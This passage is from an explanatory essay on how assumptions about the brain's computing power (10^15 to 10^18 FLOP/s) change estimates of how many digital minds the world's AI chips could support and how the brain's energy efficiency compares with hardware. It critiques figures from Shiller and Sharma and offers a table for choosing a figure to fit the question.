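Shiller uses 10^15 FLOP/s to estimate how many "digital minds" the available chips could support. He counts a system as a digital mind if it shows enough traits such as stable goals, a consistent personality and the ability to learn, whether or not it is conscious. He also estimates the number from demand, based on how many people might want a virtual friend, an assistant or a replacement for an office worker. He concludes that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, and that computing power probably won't be what limits their number.

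The last part depends on his choice of 10^15. Running 300 million minds at once would take 3 × 10^23 FLOP/s, about eight times the total in the example above. If each mind needed 10^18, they would take 7,500 times that total, and computing power would very likely be the limit. Language models are some evidence that the lower figure is more than enough for the kinds of mind he is considering, since a virtual friend needn't run continuously or do everything a brain does.

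Sharma takes 10^16 FLOP/s as the computing power of one human brain because it lies in the middle of a published range of 10^15 to 10^17. He estimates the world's AI computing in 2024 from electricity use. Data centres drew an average of 4.7 × 10^10 watts, some of which went on cooling and other overheads, and he assumes that AI used 5 to 30 percent of the rest. At 10^12 operations per joule, that gives 1.8 × 10^21 to 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP/s, equivalent to 180,000 to 1.1 million brains. He widens this range to between 10^5 and 10^7 brains to allow for uncertainty about the brain. If he had used 10^18 FLOP/s per brain, the same computing would equal 1,800 to 11,000 brains, well below his lower limit.

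### An exaflop on 20 watts

Encyclopedia entries and hardware makers often describe the brain as a computer that performs an exaflop, or 10^18 operations a second, on 20 watts. They usually give no derivation, so the claim's origin is hard to establish. The closest match is Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimate for simulating every spiking neuron. Supercomputer builders spent the following decade trying to reach 10^18, and brain simulation was a popular example of a possible use for such a machine.

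If that is the origin, the claim attributes to the brain the computation needed to update every simulated synapse on a fixed clock. Nobody has measured the brain performing 10^18 operations that a computer scientist would count as FLOPs.

The choice of figure matters most when people compare efficiency. El Capitan performs about 5.9 × 10^10 operations per joule. If the brain performs 10^18 FLOP/s on 20 watts, it gets 5 × 10^16 operations per joule, which makes it about 850,000 times as efficient. At 10^15 FLOP/s, it would be only about 850 times as efficient.

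AI hardware narrows the gap further because it uses less precise numbers. At Sharma's figure of 10^12 operations per joule for AI hardware, the brain is 50,000 times as efficient if it performs 10^18 FLOP/s and 50 times as efficient if it performs 10^15. At 10^13, the low end of Carlsmith's range, it would be half as efficient as the chips. Sharma writes that the brain outperforms several hundred to several thousand watts of AI hardware, but his own central figures give 10,000 watts. The brain may well be extraordinarily efficient, but measuring the energy a person and a machine each use on the same task would be a better way to show it.

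### Choosing a figure

The right figure depends on the question, and for several common questions it isn't a brain figure at all.

| Question | What to use | What to check as well |
|---|---|---|
| Can this computer run an AI that does a given job? | The measured operations of a program that does the job, or 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s if there isn't one | Memory and the speed of moving data |
| How many AI workers could these chips support? | The measured output of a suitable model on those chips | How often each worker is active |
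| When could someone run an emulation of a human brain? | About 10^16 to 10^18 FLOP/s for an efficient spiking model, and 10^21 to 10^22 for a detailed electrical one | Memory, brain scans and whether the model has enough detail |
| When will AI reach a given ability? | Trends in training computation, algorithms and measured ability | How the date moves if growth is faster or slower |

When a brain figure is necessary, a writer should give the answer as a range. Writing that the world's AI chips equal "between 40,000 and 40 million brains, depending on whether a brain counts as 10^18 or 10^15 FLOP/s" shows readers that most of the uncertainty is about the brain, while "4 million brains" sounds like a measurement. If the range changes the conclusion, as it does for Shiller's claim that computing power won't limit the number of digital minds, the writer should say which brain figure the conclusion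 depends on.

Some conclusions don't depend on the brain-parity figure. Sharma estimates that if the world spent all its energy on AI hardware, it could run about 2 × 10^25 FLOP/s, equivalent to 2 billion brains at 10^16 FLOP/s each. He concludes that the energy supply could support far more machine computation than people now use. The total is roughly 2,000 to 11,000 times his estimate for 2024, regardless of the brain-parity figure chosen.
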